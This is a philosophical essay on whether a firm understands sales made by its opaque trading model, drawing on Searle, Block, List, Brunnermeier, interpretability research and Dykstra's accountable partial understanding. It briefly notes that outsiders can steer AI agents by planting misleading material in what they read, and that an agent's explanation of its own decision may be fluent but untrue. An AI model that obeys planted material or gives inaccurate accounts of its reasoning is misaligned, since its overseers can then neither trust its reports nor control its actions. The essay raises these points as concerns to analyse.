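Even if Hiller and Randall are right, a group may know a great deal but understand very little of it. They imagine a Pi Society whose 1,000 members each memorise a different stretch of 1,000 digits of pi and keep a list of who comes after whom. The society might be said to know the first million digits, but this arrangement would not help it explain why any digit is what it is.

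Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, accepts that thinking, including calculation, can be distributed across people and machines, but rejects the idea that the group itself is a knower. His example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which produces knowledge of the universe only together with computers and the scientists who interpret its images. Giere regards all of these as one distributed cognitive system, but he sees no need for a distributed mind, or for distributed knowledge beyond simple collective knowledge, and he holds that the only agents in the system are human.

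Giere's position is attractive for the Hubble because astronomers learn something at the end of the process. At the dealer, the process ends in a sale, which takes effect whether or not anybody reads about it. Giere could say that a distributed system made the sale and that nobody understood it at the time. Hutchins's studies do not rule this out, since they show that groups can solve problems their members have not solved, which Giere accepts.

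Another possibility is that the software is part of somebody's mind. This would be a case of the extended mind, an idea Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In their example, Otto has a poor memory and keeps the address of the Museum of Modern Art in a notebook. Sprevak and Statham explain that Clark and Chalmers treat the notebook as part of Otto's long-term memory because it is needlessly complicated to say that he first believes the address is in the notebook and then looks it up. By the same reasoning, the stock records might be part of Ben's memory or the dealer's. But Otto can read his notebook and use what it contains, whereas Ada would find millions of numbers that mean nothing to her if she opened the file containing the learned model. Even if the file were part of her mind, she would not understand the sale any better.

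### The premise that automation strains most

Premise 3 becomes easier to defend as a firm automates, because the less its employees can explain, the clearer it is that none of them has the relevant abilities. Premise 4 is harder to assess. Other firms may find it useful to treat the dealer as an agent that dislikes losses, whether it uses Ada's rule or the learned model. But if it uses the model, they might do just as well by treating the model as the agent.

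Premise 2 is weakened most. A human trader who decides to sell copper can usually also say why, even if she sometimes deceives herself about her reasons. Ada's rule separates these abilities, since the program sells at night and the staff explain the sale in the morning. With the learned model, the dealer can still sell but may never be able to explain why. If the buyer asks, Ada may only be able to run the model again. The learned model therefore makes it plain that no employee understands the sale, but it also removes much of the reason for thinking that the dealer does.

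## Whether understanding needs a conscious mind

Many philosophers reject Delarivière's premise that understanding consists of abilities, because they think it also requires someone to whom things make sense. If they are right, a firm could sell copper, explain the sale to an auditor and answer every follow-up question without understanding any of it. The best-known argument for this objection is about a computer program, but it can be applied to firms quite easily.

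### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although that detail is not in the story. Some researchers thought such a program literally understood the stories.

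Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of them. He has done everything a computer would do if it ran the same rules as a program, so he concludes that the computer would not understand the stories either.

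Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, and even less well in German. But he thinks the computer, like a car or an adding machine, understands nothing. He suggests that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because we extend our own purposes to our tools.

The metals dealer could become such a room if its computers failed one night and a temporary clerk, Dan, ran the learned model by hand, at a speed no real clerk could manage. Sheets of unlabelled figures arrive through a slot. Dan multiplies and adds them, following instructions in a binder, then writes 1 or 0 on a card. He writes 1, and the dealer has sold 400 tonnes of copper. Dan doesn't know that the figures are about copper or that 1 means "sell".

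Dan understands less than Ada. She cannot say why the model sold at 02:14, but she knows what a sale is and that the model makes sales. Dan does not know what the symbols stand for, and Searle's argument is about this kind of ignorance. Staff who follow procedures they do not understand are often more like Ada. A payments clerk, for example, may know what a payment is but not why the form requires a particular code.

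### Whether the room as a whole understands

Searle calls the most popular objection the systems reply. On this view, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Similarly, one could say that Dan's ignorance does not matter because the dealer understands the sale.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system cannot understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

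In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland finds one mistake in the original argument and a different one in this answer. The mistake in the original argument is to infer a claim about the system from a claim about the man, who is only part of it. By the same reasoning, if Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, neither has the company he works for. Similarly, Dan has never sold any copper of his own, but his employer has just sold 400 tonnes.

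Copeland accepts that the memorising answer is logically valid, since the system is now part of the man. But the answer also relies on the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it, and Searle gives no argument for this. Copeland offers a counterexample in which researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain, which then proves theorems in a branch of logic. The man watches the formulas on a screen, but they mean nothing to him, so part of him can prove the theorems even though he cannot.

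*Block's Reply* makes a similar point about the man who has memorised the rules. He is a system that understands English, and he runs another system that may understand Chinese even though he does not.

Copeland argues only that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the room understands it. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove, and he doubts that Schank's program understood anything.

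Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, criticises a later version of the company example, in which an organisation has taxable assets in Japan although its clerk has none. He objects that company law creates organisations that can own assets, and that the room is nothing like this. Even so, the example shows that Searle's form of argument is invalid, since one counterexample is enough. But the objection matters for firms. The dealer can sell copper that no employee has chosen to sell because the law defines what counts as a sale by a company. No comparable rule defines what counts as understanding by a company, so we cannot assume that a firm understands its sales just because it makes them.

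The memorising answer does not fit most firms, since the staff are parts of the firm and no employee contains all of it. Searle has another version that fits better, the Chinese gym, in which a hall full of English speakers does the work of a neural network. In Copeland's detailed account, the players pass each other coloured tokens, following lists of how many to pass and to whom, and change their lists when a trainer shouts instructions. Eventually the gym gives correct answers to questions in Chinese, a language nobody in it speaks. A large back office could work in a similar way, with staff passing forms instead of tokens.

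Searle holds that the gym as a whole has no way of learning what any Chinese word means. Copeland replies that this does not follow from the players' ignorance, and he seems to be right. Still, most people will share Searle's doubt about the gym, which raises the question of what it lacks.

One possibility is that the gym lacks contact with the things its words are about. Searle says that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. Damper discusses a computer that controls a car engine by taking readings from it and adjusting the fuel, without needing a driver to interpret its output. The dealer's system has this kind of contact too, because its stock figures come from a warehouse and its sales send lorries there to collect copper. Searle also rejected replies of this kind, but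 the dealer does have much of the contact with the world that the gym may lack.

The other possibility is that the gym does not understand because it lacks conscious experience. Perhaps there is nobody there, apart from the players, to whom anything could make sense.

### A nation that works like a brain

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) uses a much larger group to attack functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system. He imagines that the government of China gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and one simple task. Satellites display letters to everyone to show whose turn it is. Together the citizens control an artificial body for an hour, and the whole arrangement works the same way as a particular human mind.

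If functionalism is true, the arrangement has all the mental states that person would have, including pain. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. A critic could reply that grey brain tissue looks no more capable of feeling pain. Block answers that we know brains can produce experiences because we have both ourselves, but we don't know this about nations with radios. The nation also exists to mimic a person, which is enough to explain why its artificial body winces.

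Block concludes that functionalists must give an independent reason to believe their theory. Delarivière, whose Expert Planet is a version of Block's nation, thinks the burden of proof is on functionalism's opponents, because our best explanation of other people's minds is functional and Block's unease shows only that this explanation has a surprising consequence. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland object to the thought experiment itself. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) describes their argument that representing a mind adequately in this way would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, which is more than anyone can imagine, so our intuitions about them are unreliable.

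### Whether the United States is conscious

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists who accept some fairly ordinary claims about consciousness should also accept that the United States probably has experiences of its own, beyond those of its citizens. By materialism he means the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised.

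Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks they should say the same of intelligent aliens who behave much as we do, whatever they have inside them. He describes a squid-like species that thinks with a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals. He also describes woolly creatures who enjoy Shakespeare and have ten million tiny insects in their heads instead of neurons. Since rabbits are conscious, a conscious being need not be very clever. If these aliens could be conscious, it also need not be in one piece and can have other living creatures as its parts.

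The United States then seems to qualify. It responds to threats, monitors itself through bodies like the Census Bureau, and negotiates with other countries. Its members also exchange a great deal of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and an eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. Most of what Americans see is the work of other people. If only 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication between them, then

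3 × 10^8 × 10^8 ÷ 300 = 10^14,

which is about the same as for the brain.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might not be conscious because its abilities come mainly from the abilities of individual Americans and only slightly from how they are connected. If one of the woolly aliens had just two little people in its hump, who talked to each other and steered it, it would be plausible to say that the people were conscious and the alien was not. Schwitzgebel grants this but replies that 300 million people exchanging huge amounts of information are very different from two people talking.

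This reply does not help the metals dealer, because Ada, Ben and Chen exchange only a few messages a day and are much more like the two people in the hump. Schwitzgebel says he does not know whether even a company as large as Exxon-Mobil is conscious if the United States is. He is also unsure whether he has given a reason to believe that the United States is conscious or a reason to distrust ambitious theories of consciousness.

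### Beliefs and aims without experience

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that companies are agents but doubts that they have experiences. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He distinguishes two things that people call consciousness. Awareness is having information that one can use and report, and experience is what it feels like to see red or have a headache. List thinks groups can literally be aware of things. He gives the example of his own university, which in a sense falls asleep when its offices close for the holidays and wakes up if the press uncovers a scandal.

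List uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with colleagues, to examine whether groups also have experiences. According to this theory, how conscious a physical system is depends on how much its parts determine each other's next states, which is measured by Φ (phi).

Suppose that Ben and Chen each have a switch with two positions and reset it every minute by a fixed rule. We can measure how much Ben's switch depends on Chen's by setting Chen's at random and seeing how uncertain Ben's next position becomes, given his present one. If each man flips his own switch every minute, his next position is certain, so the dependence is 0 bits in both directions. If each copies the other's last position, Ben's next position is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the dependence is 1 bit. Chen's switch depends on Ben's by the same amount, so Φ, which here is the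 sum of the two, is 2 bits.

In a larger system, there are many ways to draw a line between two parts, A and B. Φ is the total dependence across the weakest such line, after an allowance for the sizes of the parts:

Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A),

where EI(A→B) is how much B's next state depends on A. If Ada and the owner now join in with two more switches and copy only each other, a line between the two pairs crosses no dependence at all. Φ for the four of them together is 0, although each pair still has 2 bits.

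Many firms have departments that work rather like these pairs, which is List's first reason for thinking that Φ is low in firms. His second is that if some members of the board of directors, or whatever else steers the firm, started to act at random, the others would still respond sensibly, so they do not depend on each other as closely as parts of a brain do. The third is Chalmers's point that most of the thinking takes place inside individual heads. List concludes that Φ in a typical company is nowhere near that of a rat or a mouse.

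The theory also includes a rule that if one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. A firm would then have no experience, because Φ is presumably higher in its employees' brains. Schwitzgebel finds this rule hard to believe because it seems to imply that, in a large and complex enough election, one more person voting could make every voter lose consciousness without changing anyone's behaviour.

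List's other reasons do not depend on this rule, but they rely on a controversial theory. He needs only the theory's claim that a high level of consciousness requires a high Φ, but he does not calculate Φ for any actual firm. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that he reaches his conclusion too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate enough information. That may be true of some possible group, but it seems unlikely of the dealer, whose three employees do not tell each other about a cancelled order.

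### Grasping and experience

Even if firms have no experiences, they might still understand something, unless understanding requires experience. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that the grasping involved in understanding does require experience. He compares two theories of grasping. The inferential theory explains it by the role a thought plays in reasoning, which is close to Hills's list of abilities. The phenomenal theory, which he finds more plausible, explains it by conscious experience.

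He starts from cases in which people come to grasp something they already believed. Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the risks, but she grasps them and quits only when a colleague gets lung cancer. A pupil may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but grasp this much better after picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. In an example from Frank Jackson, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to grasp what she had previously only known.

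Bourget argues that when we do arithmetic with large numbers, we mostly grasp only symbols and rules. Almost everyone can see that 7 × 100 = 700. The same equation in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is much less obvious, even to people who know both notations. If we grasped the numbers themselves, he argues, the equation would be equally obvious in both.

People who do such arithmetic are then partly in the position of Searle in his room. Chen can work out that the dealer lost 400 × $210 = $84,000 on the copper it sold. By Bourget's standard he may grasp this number only weakly, but it would be odd to say that he does not understand the loss. He can compare it with other losses, explain it and avoid the next one, which is what matters in his job.

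Most of Bourget's cases fit both theories. Someone who finally sees why a proof works has a new experience, but can usually also rebuild the proof and adapt it. Mary's case is the hardest for the inferential theory, because she could already reason about colours as well as anyone. But her case is about what something looks like, whereas no particular experience seems necessary to understand why a dealer sold copper after a customer cancelled an order and the price fell.

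Delarivière goes further and denies that private states help us decide who understands something. People often feel that they understand when they are overconfident, and they can understand without any special feeling. He thinks we can identify the correct mental state for understanding why the square root of 2 is irrational only by asking what a person in that state can do. If somebody pictured a "proof" but could not use it for anything, calling it a proof would be meaningless.

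This is convincing about feelings of confidence, but Bourget means more than such feelings. His theory also allows that Ada grasps her rule while she sleeps, because she would grasp it consciously whenever she needed to. A firm without experiences could never grasp a rule consciously, except in the sense that its employees would. If the phenomenal theory and List's conclusion are both right, no reorganisation can give the dealer an understanding that its staff lack.

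### The model as the one that understands

On the ability view, the software may be a better candidate for understanding than the firm. The dealer's learned model only turns figures into sales, but suppose the dealer replaces it with an AI agent based on a language model. On Wednesday morning Ben asks the agent why it sold, and it writes a clear paragraph citing the cancelled order, the new limit and the fall in price. It also correctly works out that it would have sold 250 tonnes if only 250 had been unreserved. The agent would then have most of the abilities on Hills's list, while the firm would have them only because it could ask the agent.

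Searle would say that a man in a room could have produced the same paragraph. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his later claim that no digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning because it runs the right program. Copeland points out that neural networks need not work by manipulating symbols, so an argument about symbols may not apply to them. He adds that even if a man who simulates a network by hand understands nothing, the network itself still might. Searle himself says that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Copeland's defence of networks is weaker for the dealer's agent, however, because the agent is itself a program on a digital computer. His objection to arguing from part to whole is more useful here. The processor in the machine no doubt understands nothing, but it doesn't follow that the whole model understands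 nothing.

Block's point about mimicry is a better reason for doubt. Language models learn from huge amounts of text by people who understood what they were writing about, so we should expect them to explain sales sensibly whether or not they understand them, just as we should expect Block's artificial body to wince. The agent's paragraph is therefore weak evidence of understanding by itself. It also has to be true, and most respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues had doubts about their agents' claims.

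The dealer can check the paragraph, though. Ada could run a copy of the agent on the same figures with the loss limit back at $300. If the copy still sells, the new limit was not one of the reasons, and the agent did not understand its own sale, however good its explanation was. If the agent's predictions hold up in many tests like this, including some unlike anything in its training data, mimicry becomes a less convincing explanation. By Freeborn's test, reliable predictions would also count in the agent's favour, though *Six misconceptions about large language models* would still deny it human-like understanding.

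Whether such an agent has experiences is a separate question, and integrated information theory gives no simple answer. According to List, the theory assigns a low or zero Φ to systems in which information flows only from input to output. The original learned model may well be such a system, but an agent that reads its own earlier output before taking the next step is not, at least as a program. However, the theory applies to physical systems, so its result depends on the computer running the agent, not on how good the explanations are.

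If the agent does understand the sale, that does not support the view that understanding moves up to the organisation. Suppose the dealer rents the agent and stops paying for it in December. In January the dealer still has its staff and records, but nobody can explain the autumn's sales. The firm that bought the copper might have rented the same model, which could then understand both sides of the trade while neither firm understood its own. The understanding would be in a machine that both firms use, and it would belong to the dealer only if the agent counted as part of the dealer.

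### Understanding and moral standing

Understanding, experience and moral standing do not always occur together. A rabbit probably has experiences, and it is wrong to hurt one for fun, but it understands nothing about contracts. By contrast, List thinks that companies have beliefs and aims but little or no experience. He thinks they should answer for what they do, so an oil company should pay for its spills, but he gives them moral significance only because of what they do for individuals. He concludes that they should have only those rights that serve people's interests. He thinks the right to make contracts can usually meet this test, but he is more doubtful about the free-speech rights in political campaigns that the US Supreme Court recognised for companies in *Citizens United*.

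So proving that the dealer understood the sale at 02:14 would not give it any claim to sympathy for its $84,000 loss. Similarly, if the AI agent passed every test of whether it understood the sale, we would still not know whether switching it off could harm it. If we somehow found out that it had experiences, we would have a reason to treat it carefully, but Ada would still have to run her tests to find out whether it knew why it had sold the copper.

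## When part of the system is understood by nobody

Suppose no test ever reveals why the learned model sold at 02:14. Ben still understands the stock records and Chen the loss limit, but nobody at the dealer understands how the model got from their figures to the sale. In his Jackson Hole paper, Brunnermeier defines group understanding precisely enough to determine whether the dealer can understand the sale anyway.

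### Understanding relative to a question

Brunnermeier holds that people understand things only relative to a question. Someone who understands has a picture of how the world works that would still give the same answer to the question if they added any further correct detail about the underlying processes. A cook who wants to know how long to boil an egg can ignore the chemistry of egg white, because knowing it would not change the cooking time.

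A question in this sense has three parts: the quantity to find, the range of circumstances in which the answer has to hold, and a tolerance, which is how far two answers may differ and still count as the same. Call a person's picture M and a more detailed correct one M′. The person understands if, for every such M′ and in every circumstance in the range,

|answer from M − answer from M′| ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance.

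For example, suppose Chen wants to know, to within $1,000, how much the dealer loses when it sells copper for $210 a tonne less than it paid. He multiplies the number of tonnes by 210, leaving out only a handling charge of $2 a tonne.

| Tonnes sold | Chen's answer | Answer with the charge | Difference | Within $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $84,000 | $84,800 | $800 | Yes |
| 500 | $105,000 | $106,000 | $1,000 | Yes, just |
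| 1,000 | $210,000 | $212,000 | $2,000 | No |

Chen understands the loss if the question covers only sales of up to 500 tonnes, but not if it also covers larger ones. With a tolerance of $5,000, he would understand all three cases without learning anything new. As Brunnermeier accepts, Chen can never prove that he understands, because he cannot check every possible detail and a single overlooked one can prove that he does not.

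Unlike Boyd's conditions, Brunnermeier's definition does not mention grasping. It makes understanding depend on how well the picture fits the question, not on a person's skill in using it. This causes a problem with the learned model. Ada has an exact copy of it, and if she wants to know whether it would sell on certain figures, the copy gives the right answer, which no further detail could change. Taken literally, the definition seems to imply that she understands the model perfectly.

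Brunnermeier cannot want this result, since he worries about people who cannot understand AI systems. He could reply that a picture also needs categories that group similar situations, because neither people nor machines can go through every possible case. Ada's copy gives her millions of numbers but no categories she can think with. The reply is reasonable, but it brings back something very like grasping.

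### When a group understands

According to Brunnermeier, a group can understand something without any member having the whole picture. It does so if the members' partial pictures, joined by institutions that every member can justifiably trust, together meet the definition. He thinks trust is justified if each part has at least one member who understands it and the institutions make it possible to judge performance, notice deviations and impose consequences.

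This requires less of the members than Boyd's account does, because they don't need to share the aim of understanding anything. A secretive trading firm of the kind Lange visited might qualify, as long as each fragment of code had somebody who understood it and the firm had a reliable way of fitting the fragments together.

A firm whose software follows written rules can still fail. Knight Capital did not meet the first condition, since nobody knew what was on its eighth server. The Commonwealth Bank probably met it when the trouble began, but could not notice deviations because nobody was checking the reports against the deposits.

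The metals dealer can meet all the conditions with Ada's rule if it sets up suitable checks. With the learned model it cannot:

| Condition | Ada's rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody understands each part | Yes: Ada the rule, Ben the stock, Chen the limit and the price | No, nobody understands how the model gets from the figures to a sale |
| The dealer can judge performance | Yes, by profits and by comparing sales with the rule | Partly, by profits |
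| The dealer can notice deviations | Yes, anyone can work out what the rule required | Only crude ones, such as a sale at an absurd price |
| The dealer can impose consequences | Yes | Yes, it can withdraw the model or discipline whoever chose it |

The gap in the first row also weakens the checks, because nobody can recognise the 02:14 sale as a mistake without some idea of what the model should have done.

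### Move 37

The dealer would be even worse off if its counterparty understood it better than it understood the counterparty. Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding. One party understands how the other will respond to the situations that matter, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. This differs from what economists call asymmetric information. A used-car buyer may not know that the car has been in a crash, but would understand if the seller told them.

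Brunnermeier's example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Brunnermeier holds that AlphaGo understood the game at that moment and the experts misread it. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the point of the move.

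An opaque machine does not always have this advantage. As Brunnermeier puts it, "an erratic black box understands nothing." If the dealer's and buyer's programs cannot anticipate each other, neither side understands the other, and there is no asymmetry between them.

The Go experts' success gives Ada some hope of eventually understanding the 02:14 sale. But their task was much easier, because they knew all the rules, could see the whole board and could find out who won. If copper rises on Wednesday, Ada still won't know whether the sale was a mistake or a sensible decision that turned out badly.

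Hall (2024) raises a similar worry about trading models in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Researchers once made an image program label a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise switch a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". A person watching would find it extremely hard to tell whether the model had made an error or found something important in the prices.

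### Aspirin and easier questions

An organisation could instead ask the easier question of whether it understands the system's effects. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but no scientist explained how it works until 1971. Brunnermeier argues that society understood aspirin's effects in the meantime. Doctors did not need to know the mechanism to decide when to prescribe the drug, and learning it did not change their prescriptions. The drug's effects were stable, it could not adapt its behaviour or fake evidence about itself, and people could trust the scientific institutions that tested it.

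In the same way, Ada's one-page summary of the model and a record of its losses may be all the owner needs to decide how much money to risk. But a doctor in 1950 who knew that aspirin relieves headaches could not necessarily explain why it had failed to help a particular patient. An auditor who asks about the 02:14 sale likewise wants an explanation of a single case.

The model's effects may also be less stable than aspirin's. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates. It learns to hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall, and keeps holding them after rates start to rise. The dealer's model might have learned from years in which every sharp fall in the copper price led to another. Its record would look excellent until that pattern ended, and more tests on data from the same years would not reveal this problem.

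In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) draws a more worried conclusion from the same drug, aspirin. He dates its discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995, presumably because he counts a later and more detailed finding as the explanation. He describes using answers before anyone can explain them as taking on a debt. He thinks the debt is often worth having, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But without a theory, people find it hard to predict how a system will handle unusual cases or what will happen when several systems interact.

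He illustrates the second danger with two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary textbook about flies cost more than $1.7 million, plus $3.99 for shipping. By following the prices from day to day, he found that one seller always charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

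0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Both rules are simple enough for anyone to understand. A firm can therefore meet Brunnermeier's conditions for everything inside it and still not understand its own prices, because part of the explanation is in another firm's software.

### Finding someone who understands the model

The dealer could instead try to find somebody who understands the learned model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside such models to explain what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, reports substantial progress in identifying meaningful features in models and in tracing the parts responsible for particular behaviours. But current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does, and they need a great deal of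 computing for large models. Building one kind of tool for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and Barez and colleagues consider building it for the largest models intractable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds that most detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

Even a careful analysis of a small model may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained to do a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023 one team explained the method the networks had learned. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. By Brunnermeier's definition, a dealer that had hired the first team would have gained a member who understood the model, provided the later discoveries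 would not have changed the answer to the dealer's question.

Another difficulty is that many of these tools describe a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model, not the model itself. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how much such descriptions change when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. They used five families of small language models and compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. With one type of imitation of GPT-2, an early language model, only eight or nine of the 20 remained among the most active in the worst-affected layer after a single word was replaced with a synonym. About two remained after the whole sentence was rephrased. With another type of imitation, about 16 remained after a one-word change.

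Some of the instability came from GPT-2 rather than the tools, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the one-word changes. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of the imitations and cut the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent, but its list of features remained unstable.

The dealer's model takes in only a few hundred quantities and may be much easier to analyse than a large language model. However, researchers developed most of these methods for language models, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question how well they work on other kinds of model. At the end of 2026, Ada can hope for a better partial explanation, but she cannot count on learning why the model made a particular sale.

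She would also have to understand the explanation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes how language models can take over the slow work of labelling features, which people used to do by hand. This could save researchers a lot of time, but it could also produce explanations that nobody has understood. Brunnermeier discusses a similar problem in mathematics. If a computer has verified a proof but no mathematician can follow it, the proof is correct, yet he does not count it as part of what mathematicians collectively understand. Similarly, a correct report on the copper model would not count as part of what the dealer understands if nobody there could follow it.

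### Counting the model as a member

Some accounts of machine understanding might allow that the model itself understands how it reaches a decision. If so, the dealer could try to fill the gap by counting the model as one of its members.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) draws a parallel between companies and AI systems, both of which can be non-human agents that pursue goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls his account of group agency the most systematic recent one. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that many AI systems seem to qualify as agents under the definition List developed with Philip Pettit, which the two illustrate with a simple robot. The copper model may well qualify too, because it takes in prices, its training has given it something like the aim of avoiding losses, and it sells copper.

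But being an agent does not make the model part of the dealer. An outside broker is an agent and trades for the dealer without belonging to it. On Brunnermeier's account, the other members would also need good reason to trust the model, and this is where it differs most from a colleague. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives four reasons why handing work to software is unlike handing it to people:

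- A firm can question and punish a colleague who approves something, and the colleague has professional and legal duties.
- People work at a pace that reviewers can keep up with.
- Outsiders can steer an AI agent by planting misleading material in what it reads, which is usually easier than manipulating an employee.
- People often admit that they don't know, while AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds.

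The last two apply mainly to agents based on language models, but the first clearly applies to the copper model. The dealer can switch the model off, but the threat of this doesn't deter it in the way that the threat of losing a job can deter an employee.

Human experts can be opaque too. If the dealer employed a trader who had sold copper very successfully on hunches for thirty years but could never explain them, she would still be a member of the firm, so being unable to explain a decision cannot be what excludes the model. Unlike the model, she can tell her colleagues when she is unsure, they have learned when to rely on her, and she can lose her job. A firm could build substitutes for some of this, for instance by making the model report how uncertain it is. Whether a model can be a member may therefore depend partly on how the firm uses it.

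Even so, counting the model as a member would not help the auditor. If a member understood the sale but could not convey any of it, Ada, Ben and Chen would know no more than before. Brunnermeier requires the members' pictures to fit together, which is hardly possible if nobody can translate one of them. He also reserves the term "societal understanding" for what humans understand, so he would probably not accept the model as the missing member.

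Philosophers are also discussing responsibility in groups made up of humans and AI. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent of this kind can deserve blame. List has proposed that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous. An agreement about liability would at least settle who pays if the model makes a bad sale, but it would not help anyone understand the sale.

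### Recording who accepts which gap

Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, thinks that organisations should stop hoping to understand their software completely. They never have, he argues, and AI agents make the gaps larger and change them faster. In October 2026 he proposed that organisations aim for what he calls accountable partial understanding, which has six conditions. He writes about computer security but thinks the idea applies more widely. The dealer could meet the conditions with records like these:

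| Condition | What the dealer might record |
|---|---|
| Clear scope and stated assumptions | The tests cover sales of up to 500 tonnes and assume that the price feed is correct |
| Evidence that others can inspect | Results of tests that somebody other than Ada designed |
| Assigned responsibility | The owner accepts the remaining uncertainty |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody can explain why the model sells at one minute and not another |
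| Ability to act | Chen can pause the model at any time |
| Upkeep | Ada repeats the tests after any change to the model or the stock system |

The unknowns go into a register, where each has an owner and can trigger further tests or tighter limits. An entry can also expire, because a gap that is tolerable in an emergency may not be tolerable for years. Zittrain suggested something similar in 2022, a balance sheet of the answers that society relies on but cannot explain.

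Managers at many firms already sign off on risks, but Dykstra complains that they often don't know exactly what uncertainty they are accepting or what should change their minds. He suggests that auditors deliberately change something, such as a data feed, and measure how long the organisation takes to realise that one of its earlier claims no longer holds. The Commonwealth Bank took almost three years to do so after introducing a new transaction code.

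None of these records explains the 02:14 sale, so on that question the register is managed ignorance. But the owner also needs to know how far the dealer can rely on the model, what would make it unsafe and who has to step in. A good register could give answers that count as understanding by Brunnermeier's definition. The dealer would then understand its own position fairly well, though it still wouldn't know why its copper was sold.

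Dykstra's proposal could do harm if firms treated a signature as a substitute for knowledge. Brunnermeier wants somebody to understand each part, while Dykstra wants somebody to answer for each gap, and these may be different people. Dykstra warns against turning an employee into a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a system they were never in a position to judge. Brunnermeier has the same concern about rules that require a person to authorise large AI trades. If nobody can explain the trade, that person approves it blindly, and the rule restores liability but not control. The dealer's owner would be in this position if the register recorded that nobody could explain the model's timing but not how much that mattered.

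### Whether the gap was necessary

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll would dispute that the dealer has to accept the learned model's opacity. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that inscrutable software always results from choices by the people who control it. They built or bought it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough, so they must have had reasons, which outsiders can examine.

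Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. One is to study its design, including what it is for, how its makers tried to achieve that and which alternatives they rejected. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and effects, which anyone with access can do. Neither requires explaining every output. An advertising company may be unable to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but Kroll regards this as a design choice, since the company could have built its system differently.

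Kroll concedes that programs that learn from data are generally hard to understand at the level of their mechanism, but he thinks this barrier to understanding is illusory. He calls it malpractice for a firm to apply such a program to data without considering what the results should capture. For example, a lender's model might show that well-dressed people repay their loans more often. Fine clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a lender that tested its model properly would reject it.

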